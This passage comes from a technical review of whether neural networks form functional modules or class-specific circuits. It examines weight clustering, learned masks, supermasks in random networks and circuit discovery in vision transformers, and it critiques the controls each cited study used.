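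For each version, the researchers searched for the grouping of units with the highest modularity score. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The researchers had expected all eight versions to give similar results.

Lange and colleagues also analysed 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was present before training, so that part can't be evidence of learned functions. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training narrowed the gap between the upstream and downstream measures only slightly.

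Lange and colleagues' results also suggest that dropout produces clusters by making units redundant. Dropout raised the modularity scores without much change in the number of clusters, because the units within a cluster became near-copies of one another. If one copy drops out, another can supply the same information. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found cleaner weight clusters with dropout. A network can have redundant units without having separate units for each class.

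Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because digit recognition may have no useful modular solution. The disagreement between causes and effects might be smaller on a task with clear parts.

### Functional groups in language models

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied two large pretrained language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer is built with groups of MLP neurons, called experts, and normally uses only one expert per layer for each word. T5 has no such groups, so the researchers divided its neurons into experts after training, based on correlations among the neurons, without changing the model.

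They tested the neurons on 576 yes-or-no problems. In 529 of these, the task was to tell which of two senses a word had, and in 39 it was to tell whether a stated fact was true. The other eight were language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each problem, they picked the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer. An expert counted as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

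| Model and grouping | Functional for word senses | Functional for facts | Functional for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, pretrained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, pretrained, experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch, untrained, random groups | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch, pretrained, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch, pretrained, experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

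A quarter of the random control groups passed the test for word senses in pretrained T5. The same neurons are often good at many problems, but the test assumes that the best neurons for different problems are unrelated, so a random group that happens to include a few of these neurons can pass. The experts' advantage over random groups is therefore modest for word senses. It is much larger for facts and tasks. T5's functional experts for tasks held on average 3.3 times as many of the best neurons as they would if those neurons were spread evenly.

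To test whether T5 depends on these experts, Zhang and colleagues chose the ones whose neurons best predicted the answers on four tasks and added noise to their activations in the last four layers. Disturbing a tenth of the experts in those layers, about 3% of the whole model's, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. Above about 6%, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing an equal number of the most predictive individual neurons.

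But the same disturbance also harmed five tasks that weren't used to choose the experts, which suggests that the experts serve language tasks in general. There is no evidence of a separate expert for each task. The comparison included random neurons but no random experts, so some of the damage might come from disturbing any group of neurons that work together.

A fairer comparison used Switch Transformer, with its last four layers restricted to either the functional experts for a task or an equal number of other experts, and then fine-tuned. The average score was 74.5 with the functional experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. The small gap between the two sets shows that other experts could largely replace the functional ones after more training.

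The groups also formed early. When Zhang and colleagues ranked T5's and Switch Transformer's experts by how well they predicted each problem, the rankings became fairly stable after about 15% of pretraining, while rankings of single neurons took about 75%. The experts' rankings also stabilized faster than those of random groups, so the steadying effect of averaging over many neurons does not fully explain the difference. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to produce some functional grouping, although the groups correspond to broad kinds of language problem and overlap considerably.

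### How separate must two groups be?

Béna and Goodman instead fixed the separation in the connections and measured how much the modules specialised. Each of their networks has two modules, and each module receives its own handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must output one of them, and otherwise it must output the other. A module can therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

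If p is the share of possible links between the modules that the network actually has, and every neuron links to all the others in its own module, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

It is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the links between them disappear.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an early version of the study, used modules of 100 neurons and measured specialisation in three ways:

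- They retrained a small output layer to name either digit from five neurons at the end of one module.
- They searched for a mask that kept 5% of the network's weights and could name one digit, then counted how many of those weights lay in each module.
- They measured how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was the same and the other could vary.

Each module's score was (own − other) / (own + other), where "own" is the result for the module's own digit and "other" is the result for the other digit.

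By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where the network has fewer than 100 links in each direction between the modules, compared with 10,000 inside each one. By the mask measure, specialisation rose from the start but stayed low until Q was about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, when about 15% of all links cross between the modules, the modules could still show little or no specialisation.

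Ordinary classifiers are far from this threshold. In the pruned MNIST networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout or without regularisation, at least 70% of a typical group's link strength went to other groups. The comparison is rough, because those networks had 12 groups and their links varied in strength. But two modules that receive separate digits fail to specialise when 15% of their links cross, so there is little reason to expect specialisation in groups whose link strength mostly goes to other groups.

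The exact threshold probably depends on the task. Béna and Goodman suggest the threshold may be so extreme because the modules need to exchange only one bit of information, and they propose testing tasks that require more.

### Training the weights to cluster

If ordinary training leaves the weights too entangled, a different training method might separate them. Filan and colleagues introduced methods that encourage clusterable weights, and Golechha and colleagues later tested whether such training also separates the classes.

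Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the work to transformers in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, later renamed *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, perhaps because the longer 2025 paper had replaced it.

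The method assigns the neurons on both sides of a layer to clusters, usually four. Training then minimises the classification error minus λC, where C is the share of squared weight on connections within clusters and λ sets how strongly training favours a high C. In the 2024 experiments, C reached 0.99, so the clusters were almost completely separate in that layer. The 2025 paper assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily, because starting from clusters found in the network gave no lasting advantage. The added loss therefore creates the clusters, and they aren't evidence of groups that the network would have formed anyway.

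Golechha and colleagues measured the circuit for each class by repeatedly removing connections that did not contribute to recognising that class, then counting the weights that remained. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the clustered network, ranging from 33% to 90% more for individual classes. On MNIST, they had about 38% more on average.

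Part of this difference may arise because separating a layer into four equal clusters removes about three-quarters of its links, leaving fewer weights for any circuit through that layer to include. Having fewer weights doesn't necessarily make a circuit simpler. Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that class circuits in pruned vision transformers had far fewer weights but no fewer units. Counting the units in Golechha and colleagues' circuits would show whether they had become simpler in the stronger sense of having fewer units as well as fewer weights.

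They then tested the clusters by zeroing either one cluster or all the others. In the CIFAR-10 network, they report that one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for deer and another for trucks, and conclude that the clusters specialise in certain labels. This evidence is weak for two reasons:

- **No ordinary network for comparison.** The published CIFAR-10 results show these ablations only for the clustered network. Arbitrary quarters of an ordinary layer can also affect classes unevenly.
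- **No count of false alarms.** The test for sufficiency reports accuracy only on pictures of each class, so a damaged network that answers "deer" for most pictures would pass it for deer.

The paper also reports that the clustered network is more than 95% accurate on every CIFAR-10 class. That is surprisingly high for a network with a single convolutional layer, so the accuracy may have been measured on the training images.

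Zhang cites the work under its later title and describes it differently, saying that the circuits were smaller but the clusters were no more specialised for classes. This account is more convincing than the earlier claim, which had no control to support it. It also fits Rossigneux and Haroun's finding that enforcing clusterable weights lowers accuracy without making the modules specialise.

Golechha and colleagues' other experiments don't show that the clusters do different jobs either. A small transformer with completely clustered weights learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly. But the patterns in its representation of numbers closely resembled those in an ordinary network, which suggests that both had learned the same algorithm.

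They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small with four clusters in its MLPs, this time with an ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison. About 30% of test samples needed all four clusters in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered one, so the clusters depended less on each other. However, four clusters that had each learned to make the same predictions would also give this result, as in the network made of two identical halves.

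### When do weight clusters predict function?

In the 2025 version of their study, Béna and Goodman varied the conditions around their two modules, which helps show when a split in the connections is informative. The number of links between the modules mattered most when each module received its own input, because a module could then learn about the other digit only through those links. Cutting them therefore nearly forces it to specialise.

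When both modules received both digits, they specialised much less, and the degree of specialisation depended mainly on their size. They specialised in different digits only when each was too small to recognise both by itself. Larger modules could each learn both digits, no matter how few links connected them.

The two jobs also had to be distinct for the modules to specialise. If the two digits were often the same, recognising one revealed much about the other, and the modules stopped specialising. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets.

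Weight clusters are therefore most likely to predict function when the groups have separate inputs, few links between them, little spare capacity and unrelated tasks. Image classes don't meet these conditions well, because they share inputs and many useful features, and a network that can lose 90% of its weights has spare capacity. The layers nearest the output come closest to meeting them, but Hod and colleagues left out the fully connected layers when they clustered convolutional networks, so their negative result for classes doesn't cover the layers where a division by class is most plausible.

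## Can a mask create the structure it appears to find?

Researchers who cluster a network first group its neurons and then find out what each group does. To learn a mask, they instead choose a task, such as recognising cats, and use gradient descent to search a trained network for the parts that perform it. This can find parts that don't form a cluster. But networks also acquire their abilities through gradient descent, so the search might assemble a cat recogniser from parts that the network never used that way.

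### Learning a mask on frozen weights

Csordás and colleagues give every weight in a frozen network an adjustable number l, called a mask logit. The sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^−l), turns l into the probability of keeping the weight. All mask logits start near 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.

At each training step, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each weight, U₁ and U₂, and computes

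s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)).

It keeps the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). This formula, the Gumbel-sigmoid, lets the search try the network with and without each weight, while s still changes smoothly with l.

As in SAVED, the program runs the network with s rounded to 0 or 1 but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, a method called the straight-through estimator. If w′ is the weight after masking, each step changes l in proportion to

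−(∂loss/∂w′) × w × s(1 − s).

A mask logit rises when letting through more of its weight would reduce the error. A penalty pushes all the mask logits down, so a weight stays only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. At the end, the program keeps every weight with σ(l) above 0.5. The final mask entries are all 0 or 1, because fractions would let the search rescale weights and change what the network computes.

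The strength of the penalty affects the conclusion. If it is too weak, masks for different jobs keep many unnecessary weights, and the jobs seem to share them. If it is too strong, the masks remove necessary weights. Csordás and colleagues tune the penalty by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until performance starts to drop and then lowering it slightly.

They also checked that their method can detect sharing by editing a network so that its hidden layers received identical signals for two jobs. The masks for the two jobs then shared almost all their hidden weights.

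### Separate weights for the same job

Csordás and colleagues first tried the method on arithmetic. They trained one fully connected network to add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. With the addition mask, the network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, mostly because it added even when the input specified multiplication. Removing the addition weights left 69% accuracy on multiplication and 13% on addition. But removing the multiplication weights, which were 3.8 times as numerous, reduced accuracy on both operations to 20% or less. The masks looked perfectly specialised, although the weights the network used for the two operations were only partly separate.

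Another network computed two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, even though both perform addition. Removing the weights for one sum left the other at 92% to 94% accuracy. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on which operation is performed. Image classes share their inputs but have separate logits, so by this account they should share weights in early layers and separate near the output.

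In a further test, the researchers removed only the hidden-layer weights in one sum's mask and left the input and output layers whole. The network still got about 90% on both sums. The mask had found one set of hidden weights that could compute the sum, but the network could also compute it without them.

### Training a mask without one class

Csordás and colleagues trained a reference mask on all ten CIFAR-10 image classes, then trained ten more masks, each with one class left out. If some weights serve only cats, a mask trained without cats should drop them. They kept the reference mask for the output layer in every case, so that training without cats couldn't simply disconnect the cat logit.

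In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop was close to 100%. Airplanes were misclassified as birds or ships, which often appear against similar blue backgrounds. Without dropout, the drops in the small network were roughly 30% to 40% smaller, which fits the other evidence that dropout encourages separation.

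Csordás and colleagues interpret this as heavy reliance on weights that serve a single class, but the result is also compatible with extensive sharing of weights between classes. Suppose a fur detector helps with both cats and dogs, but another detector can replace it for dogs. A search without cat pictures can delete the fur detector, and accuracy will fall only on cats. The search also favors any change that lowers the cat logit, because "cat" is the wrong answer for every picture it uses.

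The same search would probably give a similar result on a network with random weights, provided it could find working masks there, because training a mask on nine classes rewards recognising those nine but not the tenth. A stronger test would start with the intact network and remove only the weights that the reference mask keeps and the mask without cats drops, leaving in place even the weights that neither mask uses.

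### Working masks in random networks

Masks can indeed find working classifiers in networks that have never been trained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, applied masks to randomly initialised networks and reached 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. They called these masks "supermasks". With masks learned by gradient descent, they reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10, according to Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*

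Ramanujan and colleagues gave each random weight a score and kept the highest-scoring weights, a fixed percentage of each layer. They adjusted only the scores and never changed the weights, even in the first and last layers. On ImageNet, a Wide ResNet-50 masked this way matched the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 while using fewer weights.

They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If a given subnetwork has a small probability q of working well and there are S of them, the probability that none works is about

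(1 − q)^S.

If q is one in a billion, keeping or removing each of just 40 weights gives about 1.1 trillion subnetworks, of which about 1,100 should work. The formula is only a rough guide, because subnetworks that share weights aren't independent, but large networks have vastly more than 40 weights.

Finding a mask that performs a task therefore doesn't show that the network learned the task during training. This objection is especially serious for class modules when the only evidence is a small mask with high accuracy on its class.

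The objection also applies to trained networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used masks to extract small circuits from language models. Drori repeated this work in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, with one task that made no sense. The model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it began with a male name and with "when" if it began with a female one. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took only about ten units, but the search succeeded on both.

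### How much can a mask encode?

Masks over units have fewer entries than masks over weights, but the number of possible choices is still enormous. Zhang's class circuits in a vision transformer keep about 15% of 74,160 units. If N is the number of units and p the share kept, the information in such a mask is about

N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] = 74,160 × 0.61 ≈ 45,000 bits.

There are therefore about 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ masks of this size. Zhang trains each mask on at most 1,300 pictures of one ImageNet class and an equal number of other pictures. The correct yes-or-no answers for these pictures amount to at most 2,600 bits, so a mask could in principle store every answer many times over.

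This is an upper limit, and gradient descent with a size penalty probably uses only a small part of it. Memorised answers would also fail on new pictures. But good results on new pictures don't remove the objection, because Ramanujan and colleagues tested their random networks on pictures that the search hadn't used, and found that the search had created a general ability to classify.

### Other ways to produce an artefact

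It also matters whether a mask is trained to match the true labels or the network's own decisions. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 cat pictures correctly and calls the other ten dogs. If a researcher trains a cat mask on the true labels, the mask scores best when it labels those ten pictures as cats, which means disagreeing with the network. Zhang avoids this by training each circuit to reproduce the network's own decisions. Csordás and colleagues train on true labels, as do Lee and colleagues with SAVED.

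Even the network's own decisions may not show which method it uses. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The mask training used only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by using the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model must have used the first name, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached a low error, but many of those circuits used the second name instead. Training the masks to copy the model's decisions on the same sentences would not have helped much, since both rules give the same answers there.

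A mask can also create structure through LayerNorm, which amplifies the units that survive. Suppose two units together add 2 to a token in the direction that favours "cat". If LayerNorm divides the token by 50, they contribute 0.04. If removing most other units shrinks the divisor to 4, the same two units contribute 0.5. Drori, whom Zhang cites for this effect, found that circuits became much larger when LayerNorm used the original model's divisors. This correction, which resembles Zhang's limit on amplification, didn't fully solve the problem. With it, the circuits in one model handled same-gender pairs of names better, but those in a smaller model handled them worse.

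All these masks are at least the same for every input. The mask generators in NeMo and MwT choose a mask for each input, so the choice of units could itself pass on the label, which takes only 3.3 bits for ten classes.

### Which controls would help?

No single control answers every version of the objection. The table lists the main ones.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
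| The same search on an untrained network | The search can build such a module without training | Whether the module found in the trained network is the one that network uses |
| Random masks with equally many units in each layer | Almost any part of that size would do | Whether the search assembled something new |
| Pictures not used in the search | The mask memorised its training answers | Whether the search created a new general rule |
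| Repeated searches | The result depends on the random start | Whether a repeatable result is an artefact |
| Comparing each unit's activity before and after masking | Units do a different job in the module | Whether the network needs those units |
| Removing the module from the intact network | The network can do without it | Whether spare machinery hides its normal role |

Zhang's trained circuits agree with the full model on about 90% of pictures, while random circuits of equal size agree on at most 67.9%. This rules out the possibility that any 15% of the units would work. But the comparison does little to show whether the search built something new, because a supermask would also beat a random mask easily.

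Repeated searches give mixed results. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same two CIFAR-10 classes and found an average Jaccard index of 0.93. This agreement is reassuring, but the masks started from the same values, and the same artefact could appear each time. Drori's searches were much less consistent.

Drori also compared activity before and after masking. In one circuit, a unit responded to whether the first name was male or female and helped determine the pronoun. In the original model, the same unit's activity at the end of the sentence didn't depend on the first name, so it couldn't have helped determine the pronoun there.

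Csordás and colleagues took another approach, masking only the early or only the late layers and leaving the rest of the network whole. If a mask had created a new method, the unmasked layers would probably receive signals they couldn't use. Accuracy dropped only slightly in every network they tried except one very large arithmetic network. This is good evidence that those masks kept signals the network could still use, but it doesn't show that the network depends on the selected weights.

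Ablating the module directly tests whether the network depends on it, because the search no longer determines what the rest of the network does. As usual, the effect should be compared with that of ablating random sets of the same size.

A researcher commenting on Drori's post points out that a search can delete important units in combinations whose effects happen to cancel out. The researcher proposes a stricter test of whether the kept units are enough, in which an adversary chooses which rejected units to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the error as large as possible. A circuit that works only when every rejected unit is off would fail. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a genuine circuit.

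### A well-controlled example

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses several of these controls on tasks that combine two simpler judgements. In one task, a network is given four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. It could judge "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only the combination. Other picture tasks involve the number of shapes, and the language tasks involve grammatical agreement.

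The researchers trained ResNet-50 and its wider version on the pictures, and BERT-small on the sentences. They left out their vision transformers, which never learned the picture tasks well enough. For each judgement, they trained a mask on the frozen network and tested the resulting subnetwork. They then removed that subnetwork from the full network and tested what remained.

In all 16 combinations of network and judgement, the subnetwork was significantly better at its own judgement than at the other one. Removing the subnetwork affected the two judgements significantly differently in only eight cases, five of them among the 12 picture cases. Anyone who saw only the first result would have inferred far more separation than the second supports.

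The search also found subnetworks in untrained ResNet-50s that were better at one judgement than the other. These did not differ significantly from the subnetworks in trained networks on any of the six judgements. Only ablation distinguished trained from untrained networks, and only for three of the six judgements.

The best evidence comes from the ResNet-50s that had to judge both "inside" and the number of shapes. Removing the "inside" subnetwork harmed the "inside" judgement more than the number judgement, and removing the "number" subnetwork did the opposite. This is a double dissociation, and the networks were trained without a special loss to encourage it.

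The comparison with untrained networks leaves some doubts. Lepori and colleagues tried 24 search settings for each judgement in each trained network and chose the one with the clearest separation after ablation. They reused these settings on the untrained networks, which favours the trained ones. An untrained ResNet-50 also presumably can't do the task before ablation, so ablation can't lower its performance much. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the trained network would be a more informative comparison.

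The masks' low overlap is weaker evidence of separate subnetworks than it seems. In the convolutional layers of one of these networks, the parts common to repeated searches for one judgement had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.12 with those for the other, but a rough estimate from the masks' sizes puts the chance level near 0.05. The three "number" masks also differed considerably from one another, so the search hadn't found one definite "number" module.

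The judgements aren't classes either, but the study shows that ordinary training can separate some functions in an image network. It also shows that a working subnetwork is poor evidence of such separation without an ablation.

### A less controlled example

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026), Liu, Laux and colleagues searched for separate parts in a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, and it estimates the future reward of each possible action. One set of inputs indicates the target, such as a crab or an octopus, with a 1 for that target and 0s for the others. The researchers froze the network, trained one mask per target, and repeated the experiment in a simpler grid world.

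Liu and colleagues trained the masks to reproduce the network's own reward estimates, which avoids the problem with labels. In the underwater task, after they discarded the weights that no mask used, 98.2% of the remaining weights belonged to every mask and 1.45% were specific to one target. About 85% of the target-specific weights came from the inputs that identify the target. They conclude that the network shares most of its knowledge across tasks and uses these inputs to tell the tasks apart.

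The second part of this conclusion follows almost automatically from how the inputs work. When the vehicle is looking for an octopus, the crab input is 0, so the weights on that input can't affect the output. The penalty will remove them from the octopus mask whatever the network has learned. They can remain only in the crab mask, where they count as specific to crabs.

The high sharing is also hard to interpret. The search removed only a third of the weights from the underwater network and an eighth from the grid-world network, and a weak penalty leaves unnecessary weights in every mask. The underwater network had learned a poor strategy that performed about equally on all targets, so it may have had little specialisation to find. In the grid world, most masks worked best on their own target, though the one for blue objects was less consistent.

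Liu and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network or for random masks, and they leave ablation to future work. Running the same search on an untrained network with the same inputs would show how much of the apparent specialisation comes from how the target is named in the inputs.

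## Do ordinary vision transformers contain class-specific circuits?

NeMo's loss created class modules in vision transformers, while SAVED did not find faithful ones in an ordinarily trained DeiT-small. Neither result shows how much an ordinary vision transformer uses different parts for different classes. Other researchers have looked for neurons, chains of neurons or whole circuits that serve one class in models whose training never rewarded separation.

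### Removing the neurons that respond most to a class

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, made an early attempt with ViT-Base, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The 100 classes in this dataset form 20 superclasses, such as fish, insects and people. For each superclass, they scored every hidden unit in the model's MLPs:

score = average |activation| on pictures of the superclass / average |activation| on pictures of all classes.

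A neuron that averages 0.6 on fish and 0.2 on pictures in general scores 3 for fish. The paper prints this ratio inverted, which would select the neurons that respond least to fish. The version here follows *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), which introduced the method.

Pochinkov and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the superclass fell by a target of 50% or 80%. The selected sets averaged 12.5% of the model's 36,864 hidden neurons. Twenty sets of that size add up to 2.5 times the available neurons, so some must overlap.

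The damage spread mostly to related classes. Fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to lose accuracy together, as did insects and other invertebrates. Removing the neurons for one superclass could harm a second more than removing the second's neurons harmed the first. Removals aimed at an 80% drop in accuracy were much less selective. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still carried a strong signal about the class.

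Larger groups of classes may be easier to separate. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the ability to recognise birds from vision transformers trained on ImageNet and found it highly separable from the ability to recognise everything else. But ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so this doesn't show whether the model has separate neurons for each species. In the same study, language models trained with dropout separated more easily than Pythia models, which were trained without it. This surprised the authors, who had expected dropout to spread abilities across redundant neurons, but it fits the other evidence that dropout encourages separation.

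Pochinkov and colleagues also applied their score to a vision transformer with random weights. They found much the same pattern of overlaps between superclasses as in the trained model, and see this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains useful subnetworks for training to refine. A simpler explanation is that some superclasses have visually similar images. For example, photographs of fish and of aquatic mammals probably both contain a lot of blue, so a random neuron that happens to respond to blue would score highly for both.

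Training shrank the most extreme overlaps, especially between dissimilar classes, and gave the two vehicle superclasses a large overlap that the random model lacked. Some of the sharing between related classes therefore seems to be learned. However, the comparison used only one random model, and Pochinkov and colleagues call their interpretation somewhat qualitative, so the results don't reliably measure how much of the sharing is learned.

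They also divided each layer's neurons into 96 clusters of equal size, grouping neurons with similar incoming weights. The neurons selected for a superclass were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained model than in the random one, most clearly in the early layers. Early layers are the least likely to be divided by class, so their clusters may group neurons by simpler properties, such as colour or texture.

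### One neuron in each block

The score above treats every neuron separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a "neuron path", which contains one hidden unit from each block and has a strong joint effect on the output. For a given picture, let F be the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and let w₁ to w_L be the activations of the chosen neurons in its L blocks. The method scales these activations together from zero to their normal values and computes

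score = (w₁ + … + w_L) × average of (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_L),

where the average covers the steps from zero to the normal values. The search starts in the first block, picks the neuron with the highest score, then adds the neuron from the second block that gives the highest joint score, and so on to the last block.

This score is useful for ranking paths, but it doesn't measure how much probability a path contributes. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the other neurons' derivatives as well as its own. In the largest model, the average score was 1.01, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

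Wang and colleagues then zeroed or doubled the activations along each picture's path. All four of their models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of them, MAE-B/16, had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Model | Change in accuracy, path zeroed (points) | Change in accuracy, path doubled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.4 | +2.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.3 | +5.0 |
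| MAE-B/16 | −26.5 | +7.3 |

A path in ViT-B/16 contains 12 of the model's 36,864 hidden units, so even a drop of 2.4 points is notable. Zeroing the most active neuron in each block changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in the three ordinary models. The gains from doubling are less informative, because the search uses the correct label to select neurons that raise the probability of the right answer. Strengthening those neurons should therefore correct some mistakes.

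To compare classes, Wang and colleagues found the paths for 50 pictures of each ImageNet class and counted how often each neuron appeared. In most blocks, a few neurons recurred across pictures of the same class. They then computed the cosine similarity between the counts for different classes. In their examples, classes with similar meanings tended to use similar neurons. They did not make the same comparison in an untrained model. Given Pochinkov and colleagues' result, that control is needed before concluding that the model learned the similarity.

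A further experiment kept only the five most frequent neurons per block for a class and zeroed all the other hidden units in the MLPs. Accuracy was still 54% on pictures that hadn't been used to choose the neurons, with 1,000 possible labels. This is limited evidence for very small class circuits, because the attention layers were intact and each test picture was processed with the mask for its true class, which could supply part of the answer. Choosing neurons by activation alone gave almost the same accuracy, 53%.

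Keeping more than five neurons per block reduced accuracy. That would be odd if the selected neurons were simply the ones the model normally relies on. They may instead push the output towards a label the experimenters already know. Running dog pictures through the cat mask would help distinguish these explanations.

### Tracing the connections

Żukowska and colleagues search for connections between parts of the model, so a circuit can keep an attention head's signal to one later block but remove its signal to another. For each class, their method, Vi-CD, uses 128 pictures that the model classifies correctly. Each picture has a second version in which software has replaced the object with plausible background.

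The method runs both versions through the model. A connection inside the circuit carries the signal from the original picture, and a connection outside carries the signal from the version without the object. If r(u) is the output of part u for the original and r̃(u) is its output for the edited version, part v receives

input to v = Σ [i × r(u) + (1 − i) × r̃(u)],

where i is 1 for a connection in the circuit and 0 for any other. This procedure is called activation patching. The search tries cutting one connection at a time and makes the cut permanent if it barely changes the lead of the class's logit over its rivals.

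To save time, all the attention heads in a block share a single receiving point. By this description, ViT-B has roughly 2,000 connections, so the circuits that kept near-perfect accuracy with under 10% of them had fewer than about 200. The strongest earlier method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy.

Patching gives the rest of the model more realistic inputs than zeroing does, but it also defines the circuit more narrowly. The background is the same in both versions, so patching a connection that carries only background information has no effect, and the search removes that connection. If the model used the sea to recognise ships, the ship circuit would leave that out. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for the objects themselves.

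They measure accuracy only on pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that favours that class for any picture would also score well. A test in OpenCLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, partly addresses this. The merged circuits of two classes could classify pictures of both without further training.

Circuits for related classes shared more connections. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi resembled the one for the Cardigan corgi much more than the one for the revolver, and the revolver circuit most resembled those for rifles. These comparisons need to allow for variation in the search. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for the same class, each from a different sample of pictures, pairs had a Jaccard index of only 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of a class's runs. Connections leaving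 attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, since several overlapping circuits may be able to perform the same function. They also note that small differences early in the search can compound, and larger samples of pictures gave more consistent circuits. Circuits for two classes with an index of 0.7 would be about as similar as circuits from two searches for a single class.

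They also searched for the connections that distinguish two classes from each other, using ten quite different classes, including churches, golf balls and chain saws. For every pair, most of these connections appeared in the circuits of both classes. Pooling 20 searches per class enlarges each class's set of connections and makes overlap more likely, but the result still fits poorly with their suggestion that the model has separable mechanisms for each class.

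Two circuits can share a connection without using the same information from it, because each connection carries 768 numbers. Circuits can overlap much less when they are made of smaller units. Li and Subramani used one search method to select whole attention heads and MLP blocks in two Gemma-2 language models, and found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the circuits for different tasks. When they selected neurons instead, no pair of tasks in any model had an overlap above 0.19, except two closely related sets of exam questions.

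### Circuits in DeiT-III

Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* uses smaller units than Vi-CD. Each of the 12 blocks has 6,180 units: the dimensions of both LayerNorm outputs, the attention output and the MLP output, the MLP's hidden units, and one unit each for the query, key and value of every head. Zhang tested whether pruning makes a vision transformer's decisions simpler, but the measurements of the unpruned model also give the most detailed account so far of class circuits after ordinary training.

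The main model is DeiT-III, trained on ImageNet. Zhang chose 100 classes from 13 broad groups, such as mammals, vehicles and food, and trained one mask for each class while the model's weights stayed frozen. If mᵢ is the mask logit of unit i, the search minimises

loss = classification error + λ × Σ σ(mᵢ).

The error term penalizes the circuit for disagreeing with the full model about whether the class's logit is higher than every other class's, and λ sets the penalty for each unit kept. Zhang mean-ablates the units outside the circuit, using a separate mean for each image position.

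Zhang uses the model's own answers because of an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. For each class, Zhang trained a mask to recognise pictures of an unrelated class as the target. For example, a mask for alligators would have to answer "alligator" to pictures of pizza. Using 19% of the units, these masks reached 92.9% accuracy on new pictures, while masks trained on random labels stayed near chance at 52.5%. The intact model doesn't treat pizza as alligators, so the search for a mask must have built the rule from parts that the model uses differently.

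Zhang's LayerNorm clamp limits how much LayerNorm can amplify values. It divides by max(s, s₀), where s is the current spread of the values and s₀ is their spread in the intact model. Dividing by s₀ alone made training unstable, because some averages inflated the values enormously, and nine circuits ended up with no units.

### How large are the circuits, and how much do they share?

A circuit can also look small because it copies the model badly. Zhang therefore compares circuits at matched fidelity, which means that they reproduce their models equally well. The measure is Cohen's κ:

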